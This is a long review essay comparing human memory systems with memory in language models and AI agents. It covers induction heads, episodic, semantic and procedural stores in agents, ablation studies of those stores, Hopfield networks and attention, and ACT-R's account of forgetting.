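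Later work suggests why the two abilities compete. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) analyses a two-layer transformer that learns to complete pairs of tokens. Once the weights can complete a pair, the model gets less training signal for learning to find that pair in the context. Training changes a network in proportion to its errors, so if the weights already give the right answer a probability of 95 percent, only 5 percent of the error remains to train the model to use the context. Rare pairs keep producing large errors, and the model needs the context to complete them.

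Chan and colleagues noticed that in-context learning can also fade during long training. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the loss to a mixed strategy that relies on labels stored in the weights but works only if the right label appears in the context. This strategy eventually displaces ordinary in-context learning, even though the two share some circuitry. In experiments where the test image was identical to one in the context, in-context learning persisted.

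A model can also split a single task between its weights and its context. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) describes sequences in which each symbol depends on several earlier ones. The weights store how likely one symbol is to follow another, and the model works out from the context how much each earlier position matters in the current sequence.

These results give some support to the argument that learning requires separate systems. Common items favour slow learning and rare items favour fast learning, so a learner capable of both has an advantage when its environment contains both kinds of item. However, the transformer had a store for each kind of learning from the start, so the experiments show when a learner will use two stores but not that it would develop them.

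### Induction heads and human recall

One of the best-understood attention circuits continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "lamp river glove" and "river" appears again, the circuit raises the probability that "glove" comes next. In one version, a head in an early layer marks each word with the word before it, so "glove" carries the mark "river". When "river" reappears, a second head, called an *induction head*, finds the word with that mark and copies it. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic presented evidence in 2022 that induction heads account for much of in-context learning.

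Ji-An and colleagues compared induction heads with the context maintenance and retrieval model, an influential account of how people recall lists. People who may recall words in any order tend to follow one word with another that was close to it in the list, more often a later word than an earlier one. The model explains this with a mental context that drifts as each word arrives:

new context = *ρ* × old context + *β* × contribution of the current word

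The value of *ρ* keeps the strength of the context constant. With *β* = 0.7 and unrelated words, the current word contributes 0.70, the one before it 0.50 and the one before that 0.36. This is a running average, like the one that lost the information about the hailstorm. But the model also links each word to the state of the context when the word appeared. Recalling a word brings back that state, which cues the neighbouring words.

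An alternative version of the induction circuit works in much the same way. The first head finds the earlier occurrence of the current word and retrieves its position, and the second uses that position to find the next word. Ji-An and colleagues fitted the human recall model to attention heads in 12 language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable values. In the Pythia models, the preference for nearby words grew stronger during training.

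The researchers then disabled the 10% of attention heads that most resembled the model of human memory, and tested how much a long context still helped each language model predict ordinary text. In most of the models, this reduced the benefit of a long context more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads. Ji-An and colleagues warn that other heads may compensate for the disabled ones, and that the disabled heads might help prediction for reasons unrelated to their resemblance to human memory.

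The resemblance looks weaker in the models' output. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues gave language models 500 common words in random order, then repeated one from the middle. A person given that cue might recall any of the word's neighbours. Several models strongly favoured the word that had come immediately after it, but gave the other neighbours no more probability than distant words. Llama showed almost no preference.

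The two studies measured different things. Ji-An and colleagues fitted the scores that attention heads assign before the model converts them into shares of attention. The conversion magnifies differences, so a neighbour that scores 5 points below the next word receives a share less than 1 percent as large. A broad, human-like pattern in the scores could therefore produce a narrow preference in the output.

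Bajaj and colleagues also tested whether induction heads cause the preference for the next word. A version of Mistral trained to follow instructions gave the next word a probability of 1.4 percent after they disabled 100 induction heads and 6.9 percent after they disabled 100 other heads. They then showed models how to repeat lists of 14 letters in order and asked them to do it. A version of Llama, also trained to follow instructions, normally moved on to the correct next letter 98 percent of the time. This fell to 28 percent without 50 of its induction heads, but only to 90 percent without 50 other heads. Performance on this task collapsed when they disabled any 100 heads, so damage at that level was not specific to induction heads. All the models in this study had between 7 and 9 billion weights, and much larger ones might behave differently.

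### Memory for when something happened

Recalling an event also requires information about when it happened. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) studied this using Agatha Christie's novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. They showed pairs of 50-word passages to 97 people who had finished the book in the previous 30 days and asked which passage came first. Two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, answered the same questions with the whole novel in their context.

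Both people and models did better the further apart the passages were. The smaller model's accuracy did not differ significantly from the human readers', but the larger model was more accurate for passages between 16,000 and 24,000 words apart. The comparison is loose because the people had to remember a book they had read days or weeks earlier, while the models still had access to every word.

A reader could work out the order of passages from the plot, since a murder comes before its solution. To test whether the models did this, Pink and colleagues divided the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled them. The models were about as accurate at ordering passages in the shuffled text as in the original, so they did not depend on the plot.

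In each model, one attention head carried most of this information. Its output contained a number that rose or fell steadily with a passage's position in the text. When a passage appeared again in a question, the head retrieved the number from the original occurrence. Removing only this number from the head's output, and only while the model processed the two passages in the question, lowered average accuracy by 10 to 15 percent and left both models near chance. Amplifying it improved the smaller model's accuracy by up to 9 percent.

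The models learned this code during training rather than copying it from the information that transformers usually receive about each token's position. The code persisted when the researchers switched off that information, and a model with random, untrained weights showed little sign of it. This is some of the best evidence that training can produce a specialised part of memory that nobody planned. The head is a component of the kind that Cabeza and Moscovitch describe, not a separate system for events, because it reads from the same cache used for everything else.

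### Facts and procedures in the weights

The weights could also contain a division that nobody designed, with facts in one part and skills in another. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, approached this question through the training data. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones to two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For each answer and each document in a sample of 5 million training documents, they estimated how much the answer's probability would have changed if the document had counted slightly more in training.

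The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55 percent of the factual questions in the smaller model and 30 percent in the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero, even though answers to many of the individual steps appeared elsewhere in the sample. Documents that helped with one mathematical problem tended to help with others of the same type. For problems about finding the slope of a line, for example, the influential documents often explained the method or contained code for it.

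The models therefore learn facts from documents that state them and procedures from documents that demonstrate them. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only a small part of the training data and only the feed-forward weights, so they could have missed rare documents with a large influence on reasoning. Their results also do not show that a model stores the two kinds of knowledge separately, because they concern only what it learns from. A person can learn a city's street names from a map and its shortcuts from experience, and store both in the same memory.

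Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, came closer to testing storage by removing parts of the weights of OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data are public. A *direction* in the weights is a combination of small changes to many weights, and some directions matter to more texts than others. A change that increases the model's error by 1 on half of all texts raises the average error by 0.5, while a change that increases it by 100 on one text in 10,000 raises the average by only 0.01. In three late layers, the researchers kept the directions with a large average effect and removed the rest, expecting this to erase material that the model used only in narrow circumstances.

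| Task | Performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source in the context | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from the weights alone | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised training text word for word | 3–16% |

The edit impaired the model's recall of facts from its weights but mostly preserved its ability to find facts in the context, which supports the view that these are different processes. It also preserved logical reasoning, as one would expect if the model stored facts and procedures separately. But it impaired arithmetic even more than factual recall. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, and then gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

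Arithmetic is an imperfect counterexample, because people may remember small sums as facts, and Merullo and colleagues consider the possibility that the model had memorised its arithmetic too. The edit's uneven effect on facts is a clearer sign that the boundary does not lie between facts and skills. The model's accuracy on common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed little, while its accuracy at naming the heads of companies fell by 78 percent. The edit thus seems to separate widely used knowledge from narrowly used knowledge, whether facts or skills.

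The results also vary gradually, with no obvious gap, which fits what Gentry and Buckner would expect better than it fits two distinct systems. And they show only a single dissociation, so logical reasoning might tolerate more damage than recitation does.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) treats the mixing of knowledge and reasoning as a problem to correct. The researchers trained models on abstract, rule-based data before ordinary text, code or mathematics, and this improved the later training. If the method helps a model keep procedures separate from facts, that separation will be partly a result of its designers' choices.

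### What counts as unplanned

Engineers built the division between weights and context, so it is not evidence that learning produces separate memory systems. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention in 2014 so that a translation program could draw on every word of a sentence, and Vaswani and colleagues later built the transformer around it. Developers also choose to freeze the weights after training. However, engineers did not design the ability to learn new tasks from the context. Chan and colleagues' transformers all had attention, but those trained on unsuitable data failed to learn this way.

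The design of the network matters too. Chan and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which compress earlier input into a state of fixed size, and these never learned from the context. Ivan Lee and colleagues reported in 2023 that recurrent networks could learn from context on some other tasks, so attention may make in-context learning easier without being essential. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) similarly found that both transformers and state-space models, which also compress earlier input, favour information near the beginning or end of the context.

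Similarities between models and people can also come from the training text. Writers mention things in the order they come to mind, so text may carry traces of how human memory works. A network that learned to predict such text would pick up a preference for neighbouring items even without another reason to develop one. The induction heads that Ji-An and colleagues studied might resemble human recall because of this, because copying repeated sequences is generally useful, or for both reasons. The same uncertainty applies to the time code in Llama. Pink and colleagues showed that the model's built-in position information was not responsible for the code, but the model still learned it from human writing.

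Chan and colleagues' models learned from images and labels instead of prose, so in-context learning doesn't require training on human writing. But the researchers deliberately gave the training data some of the statistical properties of language. Those properties also occur elsewhere. An animal, for example, may meet the same individual several times in one afternoon and then not again for months. A more direct test would train the same kind of network on sequences that human memory did not shape, such as weather records or a robot's sensor readings, and look for the same heads and codes.

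Until someone does this, the differences between language models and people are more informative than the similarities. Training on human text could well have led the models to organise their knowledge as people do, but they seem to keep facts and skills in the same weights, without a clear boundary between them, and to use one store for both current tasks and past events.

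## Why AI agents are given episodic, semantic and procedural stores

A language model loses what it learned from its context when the user opens a new conversation. An agent that works on a project for weeks needs to keep that information, so developers save it outside the model, in files or databases, and write software that copies the relevant parts back into the context. Many developers sort the information into episodic, semantic and procedural stores. If they settled on this division because others failed, it would be evidence that capable minds in general need it, but the resemblance to human memory is much weaker evidence if they took the division from psychology.

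### The CoALA framework

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applied the scheme to agents built on language models. Its framework, CoALA, takes Soar as its main example of a cognitive architecture. A program surrounding the language model repeatedly retrieves memories, has the model propose and compare actions, carries out one of them and sometimes saves what it has learned.

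Working memory in CoALA holds the agent's goals, recent observations and retrieved knowledge. It persists between calls to the model, which receives only the parts that the program puts into its context. Episodic memory holds records of earlier cycles, and semantic memory holds knowledge about the world and the agent itself. Procedural memory covers the agent's code and the model's weights. The weights fit this category poorly because they also hold many facts.

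Sumers and colleagues described five existing agents in these terms. Three had no long-term store of their own. Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, kept a library of skills written as program code. Generative Agents, which simulates people in a small town, kept records of events and conclusions drawn from them. None of the five had all three long-term stores, so the complete scheme was more a proposal for future agents than a summary of what engineers had already found necessary.

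### One request, from record to rule

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, illustrates the scheme with an agent that handles returned goods. Suppose a customer writes, "My lamp arrived on Monday with a cracked base. Please text me, don't phone." The message enters the context, which serves as the agent's working memory.

*ENGRAM* (Patel and Patel, 2025) describes a simple way to save such a message. A language model acts as a router, selecting which of three stores should receive it. Here it would select the episodic store for the lamp's arrival and the semantic store for the customer's preference, and skip the procedural store. The model then writes a short, dated record for each chosen store. Another model converts each record into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

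A week later the customer asks what is happening about the lamp. The program makes an embedding of the question and compares it with every record:

similarity = (sum of the products of matching entries) / (length of the question's list × length of the record's list)

Here "length" is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The program takes the best matches from each store, merges them, removes duplicates and puts up to 25 records into the context. The agent can now answer by text message and mention the cracked base, although the model's weights have not changed.

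After hundreds of similar requests, the agent may save a general rule, for instance that customers can have an express replacement if their goods arrived damaged within the past seven days. A stored script may list the steps for sending one. When another customer reports a broken lamp, the agent loads the rule and the script along with the details of the new case.

This resembles consolidation in complementary learning systems theory, except that the general knowledge is stored as a sentence instead of as many small changes to weights. The step is also unreliable. Developers either write fixed rules for what the agent should generalise or have a language model summarise the records periodically, and *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* calls both methods fragile. If the summary leaves out an exception for sale items, the agent will repeat the mistake in every later case that involves one.

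### Sound engineering or borrowed labels

One explanation for the resemblance to human memory is that events, facts and skills need different treatment, so any engineer would separate them. An agent adds events to a log and looks them up by date, replaces facts when they change, and revises skills after trying them out. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (Roynard, 2026) makes this argument about update rules. It criticises NornicDB, a database in which episodic memories lose half their weight in 7 days, semantic ones in 69 and procedural ones in 693. At that rate, a fact would have less than 3 percent of its weight left after a year, although most facts would still be true. Roynard proposes keeping a fact until a better one replaces it, letting an experience fade unless it recurs, and changing a rule of behaviour only when enough evidence has built up.

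Skills may also need a different kind of search. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025) tested six methods of finding a stored procedure that suits a new task. Methods that scored 84 percent in familiar settings scored 59 percent in new ones, partly because the embeddings captured little of the order of the steps. Order matters much more in instructions, such as switching off the power before opening the case, than in a list of facts.

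Ordinary business software gives this explanation some independent support. A bank keeps a log of transactions, a table of current balances and the program code that processes them, and nobody designed this arrangement to imitate human memory. Even here, though, the separation is a matter of efficiency, since the bank could recalculate every balance from the log but keeps the table because looking up a number is faster.

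The other explanation is that designers copied the labels, and judging by their papers, many almost certainly did. Patel and Patel cite Tulving for their episodic and semantic stores, and Cohen and Squire for the procedural one. *FileGram* (2026), which describes an agent that learns about users from how they handle files, credits its three channels directly to surveys that recommend the division used for human memory. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) says its system implements CoALA's procedural module, which it calls the most neglected of the four. Roynard lists nine sources that point towards his separation of stores, but admits that several of them go back to Tulving.

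Some designs use the labels without the differences that would justify them. ENGRAM's three stores share one database and one search method, and differ mainly in the fields of their records. By Sherry and Schacter's definition, this is closer to one memory system than to three. In *RecMem* (2026), the episodic memories are summaries of conversations, and the semantic memories supply the fine details that the summaries leave out. Human memory tends to do the reverse, keeping the detail in episodic memory and the gist in semantic memory.

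Researchers who classify agents by how they work also use other divisions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, distinguish factual memory, working memory and experiential memory, which improves an agent's problem-solving. They note that the same store can serve as short-term or long-term memory, depending on when the agent reads from it and writes to it. *Agent Memory* (2026) sorts ten systems into those that keep the whole history in the context, those that search separate passages, those that add a structure such as a graph, and those in which the agent manages its own memory.

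The labels therefore come from psychology. The design may still be good, and experiments on agents can test this more directly than experiments on people, because a developer can remove or merge an agent's stores at will.

### What happens when researchers remove or merge stores

Several studies have removed one memory store at a time from an agent. *Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?* (2026) did this with an agent that tests phone apps, over 12 runs of four tasks. *SimSkill* (2026) compares two underlying models in an agent that sets up traffic simulations. *HIMM* (2026) studies an agent that explores a building to answer questions about it.

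| Study and measure | All stores | Without episodic | Without semantic | Without procedural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?*, runs passed out of 12 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| *RecMem*, score | 81.1 | 79.9 | 70.6 | No such store |
| *HIMM*, score with GPT-4o | 65.6 | 60.9 | Not comparable | No such store |
| *SimSkill*, tasks solved with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38 | No such store | 37 | 35 |
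| *SimSkill*, tasks solved with Qwen3.7-Max | 23 | No such store | 20 | 19 |

Agents usually do worse without one of their stores, but how much worse varies widely. Removing either the semantic or the procedural store made the app-testing agent fail completely, perhaps because its developers had built it around them. SimSkill's agent still solved 34 tasks using DeepSeek and 16 using Qwen with no memory. Each store helped it solve the same number of additional tasks whether or not the other was present, which suggests that they supplied different useful information.

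Removing a store also removes its contents, so these results show that the agents needed the information, but not whether they needed a separate store for it. A fairer test would put the same records into one store. Patel and Patel tried something like this with ENGRAM on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. ENGRAM answered 77.6 percent of the questions correctly with three stores and 46.6 percent with a single merged one.

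That result is only weak evidence for separation, because the merged store probably differed in some other way too, such as how it recorded messages. ENGRAM scored 66.6 percent with only its episodic store, 61.6 percent with only its semantic store and 55.1 percent with only its procedural store. A merged store that held all the same records should not do so much worse than any one of its parts.

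Patel and Patel attribute the advantage of three stores to each type of record having its own places in the search results. In a single ranking, 25 near-identical remarks about a dog could take all the places and exclude the one record that gives the dog's name. Reserving places for each type prevents this, but so would requiring a single store to return varied results.

Roynard ran a small comparison using 80 questions about contradictions and the timing of events. Separate stores with different update rules scored 46.3 percent, against 33.4 percent for one undivided store. But the program that sent each question to a store was given the correct category in advance. When Roynard replaced it with one that guessed the category from keywords, in a test on just two conversations, the undivided store outscored the separate stores by 12.5 points. Separate stores can therefore perform worse than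 a single store if the agent can't tell which one to search.

The tests are also questionable. Roynard cites an audit that found errors in 6.4 percent of LoCoMo's official answers. It also found that the language model that graded responses accepted 63 percent of those the auditors had deliberately made wrong.

### Raw logs, plain files and long contexts

A simpler agent keeps its whole history unchanged and searches it when necessary. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian et al., 2026) compared this approach with 11 dedicated memory systems on three benchmarks, using three language models. The simple method split the history into passages and retrieved, in one or two rounds, those whose embeddings best matched the question. The two-round version beat the dedicated systems in 90 of 99 comparisons.

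The results for LongMemEval, a test of memory for long chat histories, show the pattern.

| Percentage of answers correct | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 9.0 | 9.0 | 17.6 |
| Whole history in the context | 58.6 | 68.4 | 84.0 |
| Best of the 11 memory systems | 71.0 | 79.4 | 84.0 |
| Two-round search of the raw history | 72.2 | 81.4 | 90.0 |
| Only the relevant passages | 73.4 | 84.6 | 92.8 |

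He and colleagues traced the losses to how the memory systems processed the original text. Some systems dropped facts when they summarised a conversation. Others kept the facts but reworded them or spread them over several records, which made them harder to find. The same processing helped with some questions that simple search got wrong, but usually too few to make up for the losses. The 11 systems use many kinds of structure, so the study is stronger evidence against elaborate processing in general than against the three human categories.

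*When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares Refind, an agent that searches an ordinary keyword index of unaltered chat messages, with other memory systems, including MIRIX, which stores different types of memory separately and routes each search to them. Refind can search up to four times, read the messages around a match, restrict the dates and skip conversations it has already seen. It averaged 58.2 percent on six tests, compared with 53.2 percent for HippoRAG 2, which builds a graph of the history, and 34.4 percent for MIRIX. A single keyword search scored 48.8 percent, so much of Refind's lead over it comes from searching repeatedly. The other systems' scores came from an earlier study, and all of them used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards.

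Li and colleagues regard structure imposed in advance as a guess about future questions. Brown's argument for keeping episodes also rests on not knowing what those questions will be. The success of raw logs therefore supports keeping records of single events but casts doubt on the need to sort them.

Other recent studies find that simple methods do well. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) tested 29 memory systems on 150 programming tasks with a relevant project history. In a single run each, a dedicated system from Tencent solved 77 tasks and a basic text search solved 75. *From Everything-is-a-File to Files-Are-All-You-Need* (2026) describes agents that use ordinary files as their default memory. In a research system built by Anthropic, for example, several agents write their findings to a shared memory for a lead agent to read.

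Plain text search has limits. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) reports strong results from searching an unaltered history, but only with one model, and notes that the method works less well when an agent cannot guess the right search terms. An agent that searches for "lamp" will miss a complaint about "the light in my hall". Very large collections also need an index. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), replacing the index with a text search of one chronological log lowered performance on two long tasks, even with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model. Removing the procedures the agent had written also lowered performance.

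Putting the entire history into the context avoids search altogether. On MINT-Eval, the hardest of He and colleagues' three benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Luna did best with this method, getting 39.7 percent right, compared with 34.5 percent with two-round search. But the method is slow and expensive. Patel and Patel measured a typical response time of 9.9 seconds with the full history and 1.5 seconds with ENGRAM. A million-token context also holds only about 750,000 words, so an agent that reads and writes a million words a day would fill it in less than a day.

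All of these agents have more than one kind of memory, because the language model's weights hold general knowledge and skills. A raw log adds separate records of particular events. This combination resembles the pair of learners in complementary learning systems theory, and it has no special store for facts. The evidence for written procedures is better, but an agent can keep them in the same files as everything else.

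### Titans and Nested Learning

An agent could also store new information in the model itself. Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni at Google described a design for this in *Titans: Learning to Memorize at Test Time* (2024). Titans uses attention for recent text and adds a small network whose weights keep changing while the model reads. Like attention, this network links keys to values. For each new piece of text, it tries to produce the right value from the key, and the size of its error determines how much it learns:

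update = *η* × previous update − *θ* × slope of the error

new weights = (1 − *α*) × old weights + update

The slope of the error shows which way and how steeply the error rises as each weight changes. The *η* term carries forward some of the previous change, so the memory also retains something of what follows a surprising passage, and *α* controls forgetting.

Suppose the network has a single weight, which should be 1, and the error is the squared difference from 1. With *θ* = 0.1 and the other two settings at zero, one example raises a weight of 0 by 0.2 but a weight of 0.9 by only 0.02, so the network learns ten times as much from the example when its weight is far from correct as when it is nearly correct.

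Behrouz and colleagues extended the idea in *Nested Learning* (2025) with Hope, a model containing a series of blocks that update at different intervals. If one block changed every 16 tokens, another every 256 and another every 4,096, a text of a million tokens would change them about 62,500, 3,900 and 240 times. The blocks thus fill in the range of update rates between an ordinary model's context and its fixed weights. Like the compartments of the fruit fly's memory, they don't correspond to facts, events or skills.

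These designs show that engineers can divide memory by speed instead of by content. The designs are less suited to recalling a particular event, because each block stores many things in shared weights, where later learning can disturb them. An agent that has to report exactly what a customer wrote in March would do better with a log. The published experiments used small models of around a billion weights and did not compare them with agents that keep separate stores. The designers also considered psychology. The Titans paper compares its parts to human short-term and long-term memory, and cites the human tendency to remember surprising events.

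### Google DeepMind's list of abilities

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework for comparing AI systems with people (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The framework divides general intelligence into ten faculties, one of which is memory. It proposes testing AI systems on each faculty with tasks their developers have not seen, and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.

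The memory section lists semantic, episodic and procedural memory, prospective memory (remembering to do something at the right moment), and forgetting what is wrong or out of date. For the returns agent, prospective memory would mean checking on Friday that the new lamp had arrived. The agent could set a calendar entry for this, where a person might remember unaided.

Burnell and colleagues define all of these as abilities, and cite Marr for the difference between what a system does and how it does it. They expect that some aspects of human cognition won't be relevant to artificial systems. In a footnote, they warn that memory mechanisms such as short-term and long-term memory are specific to humans and may not matter for AI. An agent with one undivided log could therefore get full marks. Roynard presents the framework as support for separate layers of storage, but a list of abilities cannot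 support a claim about how storage is organized.

Burnell and colleagues' framework predicts that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will fail at some tasks that most people can do. They drew up the list from research on humans, and they acknowledge that experiments have yet to establish how each faculty affects performance. They also recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, instead of the language model alone. This makes it harder to say what counts as memory. If a system can look up a historical date on the internet, a question about that date tests its ability to search.

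### Whether general AI needs human-like memory

In *Episodic Memory is the Missing Piece for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025), Mathis Pink and colleagues argued that an agent that works over long periods needs human-like memory with five properties. The memories must last, the agent must be able to reason about them explicitly, and it must form them from a single exposure. Each memory must also be specific to one occasion and include its context, such as when and why something happened. A model's context window and weights each lack some of these properties. The weights, for example, last indefinitely but don't normally record an event after one exposure.

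This is a good argument for giving agents the ability to remember particular events. A dated log with competent search largely provides all five properties, because each entry lasts, comes from one event, records its circumstances and enters the context as text that the model can reason about. It also keeps the exact words, which human memory rarely does. So an agent can have what Pink and colleagues ask for with a much simpler design than human memory.

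Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set a stricter standard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). On their tests, which are based on a theory of human intelligence, GPT-5 scored 57 percent overall but close to zero for storing new long-term memories. In their view, long contexts and searches of outside records can hide this weakness but don't fix it. Whether current agents have long-term memory thus depends partly on whether an agent's files count as part of the agent. DeepMind's approach would count files built into the system, while Hendrycks and colleagues want the system itself to learn.

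Their objection is somewhat persuasive for skills. A person who has handled returns for a year notices more and decides faster, and a file of notes may not give a model with fixed weights the same fluency. That is a reason to let the weights change, which Titans and Hope do without dividing memory into human categories. It would be a reason for separate stores only if a model that continually updated its weights still did better with separate stores.

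Researchers disagree about how soon agents will learn this way. In early 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named long-term memory among the capabilities AI systems still lacked. That year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that by about 2032, AI would learn on the job as easily as a person. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, places a related change in March 2027, when a fictional company gives its agents a memory made of lists of numbers instead of text. Such a memory could hold more than written notes, but people would be unable to read it, and labels such as "episodic" might not describe anything in it.

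## Which ways of storing, recalling and forgetting carry over to other minds

Two minds can divide memory differently and still recall things in the same way. An agent that searches one long log has no separate stores for facts and events, but like a person it has to find a whole record from part of its contents and decide which records are worth retrieving. These processes might therefore be more widespread than separate stores for facts and events. Other features of human memory, such as its small working memory and its tendency to get details wrong, look more like limits of the brain. AI systems can help show which features are specific to the brain, because they do some of the same tasks on very different hardware.

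### Completing and separating patterns

People can recall a whole memory from part of it, as when the smell of wet tarmac brings back an entire driving lesson. Complementary learning systems theory attributes this ability, called pattern completion, to the hippocampus. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a simple neural network that does something similar. It stores each memory as a pattern of activity. Starting from an incomplete or noisy version, the network changes step by step until it settles on a stored pattern, usually the closest one.

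Hopfield's network holds few memories for its size. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, put its capacity at about 138 random patterns for 1,000 units, allowing for small errors. They built on work by Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield to develop a *modern Hopfield network*, whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of entries in each pattern. It updates its state by the rule

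new state = *X* softmax(*b* *X*ᵀ cue)

Here *X* is a table whose columns are the stored patterns. Multiplying *X*ᵀ (the same table with its rows and columns swapped) by the cue gives each pattern a match score. Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and multiplying by *X* blends the patterns in those proportions. The number *b* sets how strongly the best match dominates.

Suppose a driver has stored three memories, and a cue about rain and a junction matches them with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

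| Stored memory | Match score | Share when *b* = 1 | Share when *b* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalling at a junction | 2 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Stalling on a hill | 1 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Practising parking | 0 | 0.09 | Almost 0 |

With *b* = 4, the new state is almost exactly the memory of the junction, including details missing from the cue, such as the instructor's remark. With *b* = 1, a third of the new state comes from the other two lessons.

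Ramsauer and colleagues showed that this rule is the attention calculation in a transformer. The cue is the query, the stored patterns are the keys, and *b* is 1 divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key. One update of the network equals one attention step, apart from a final multiplication that turns keys into values. A Hopfield network can repeat the update, whereas an attention layer runs once. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one update is usually enough if the stored patterns are sufficiently different.

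This condition explains why completion needs pattern separation. The error in a retrieved memory shrinks exponentially as the gap between its match score and the next-highest score grows. If two rainy lessons match a cue with scores of 2 and 1.9, the driver recalls a mixture of 60 percent of the first and 40 percent of the second, even when *b* is 4. Raising *b* to 40 would give the better match 98 percent, but then a tiny error in the cue could make the driver recall the wrong lesson. Another solution is to give similar experiences more distinct codes before storing them, as the hippocampus and the fly's mushroom bodies appear to do.

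Blending memories is sometimes useful. When several stored patterns resemble one another, the modern Hopfield network can settle on their average, much as Hintzman's MINERVA 2 produces a typical case from many traces. Ramsauer and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layers of transformers mostly average over all the stored patterns, while those in higher layers average over smaller groups of them. Attention can recover a single memory, but much of the time it averages several.

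In his 2026 talk at ICLR, McClelland used the modern Hopfield network to connect the brain's learning systems with transformers. He also described his laboratory's plans for models that share more of the brain's properties, which he hopes will overcome some limitations of current AI. The connection is mathematical, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) classifies the resemblance to memory in the cortex as a functional analogy. Engineers did not derive attention from a known biological mechanism, and the usual method of training transformers does not support the comparison with how brains learn.

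The equation also leaves out part of human recall. *Predictive Associative Memory* (2026) points out that a Hopfield network stores patterns without links between them. A person who remembers stalling at the junction may then remember the drive home, although the two scenes look nothing alike. Transformers can make some of these steps with other circuits, such as induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence.

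Any mind that doesn't already know where a memory is stored has to find the whole memory from part of it. The need to keep similar memories separate depends more on the mind's design. A computer can store two similar messages at different addresses without either damaging the other, so it doesn't need distinct codes to protect them. But if it searches by similarity, it still has to tell them apart when it retrieves one.

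When a model compresses its past into a fixed set of connections, its memories share storage, which makes exact details harder to recall. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) reports that the best of these models perform about as well as transformers on average across many language tasks but do much worse at precise retrieval. Some engineers therefore combine the two designs. *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems* (2025) similarly pairs a modern Hopfield network with a second network that generalises, so that the model can learn new handwritten digits without losing old ones.

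### Forgetting and the chance of needing something again

Forgetting may be a sensible response to limited resources. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, proposed that human memory keeps available what people are most likely to need. They examined how often words recurred in *New York Times* headlines and in parents' speech to children, and how often the same people emailed Anderson. In all three, an item was more likely to reappear if it had appeared often or recently. People likewise remember something better if they have encountered it often or recently.

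Schooler and Anderson (1993), in *Recency and Context*, found that the odds of a word appearing in the day's headlines fell as a power of the number of days since its last appearance. Under a power law, each doubling of the delay reduces the odds by the same proportion, so the decline is fast at first and then slows. This power law accounted for 99 percent of the variation. A power law also fitted Squire's data on how well people recognised the names of television programmes up to 15 years after their cancellation.

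ACT-R, the architecture that Anderson helped to develop, includes this idea in its formula for the activation of a memory:

activation = ln(*t*₁^(−*d*) + *t*₂^(−*d*) + … + *t*ₙ^(−*d*)) + boost from the current context

Each *t* is the time since one past use, and *d*, usually 0.5, sets the rate of decay. The first term reflects the odds that the memory will be useful, given how often and how recently the model has used it. ACT-R also adds random noise. The higher the activation, the faster and more reliably the model retrieves the memory.

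Suppose a driver used one street name yesterday and another 4, 9 and 16 days ago.

| Activation before any boost from context | Used once, 1 day ago | Used 4, 9 and 16 days ago |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| After another 84 days without use | −2.22 | −1.17 |

The two names are about equally available today. Twelve weeks later, the name used three times has almost three times the estimated odds of being useful, because a difference of a few days in when the names were used no longer matters much.

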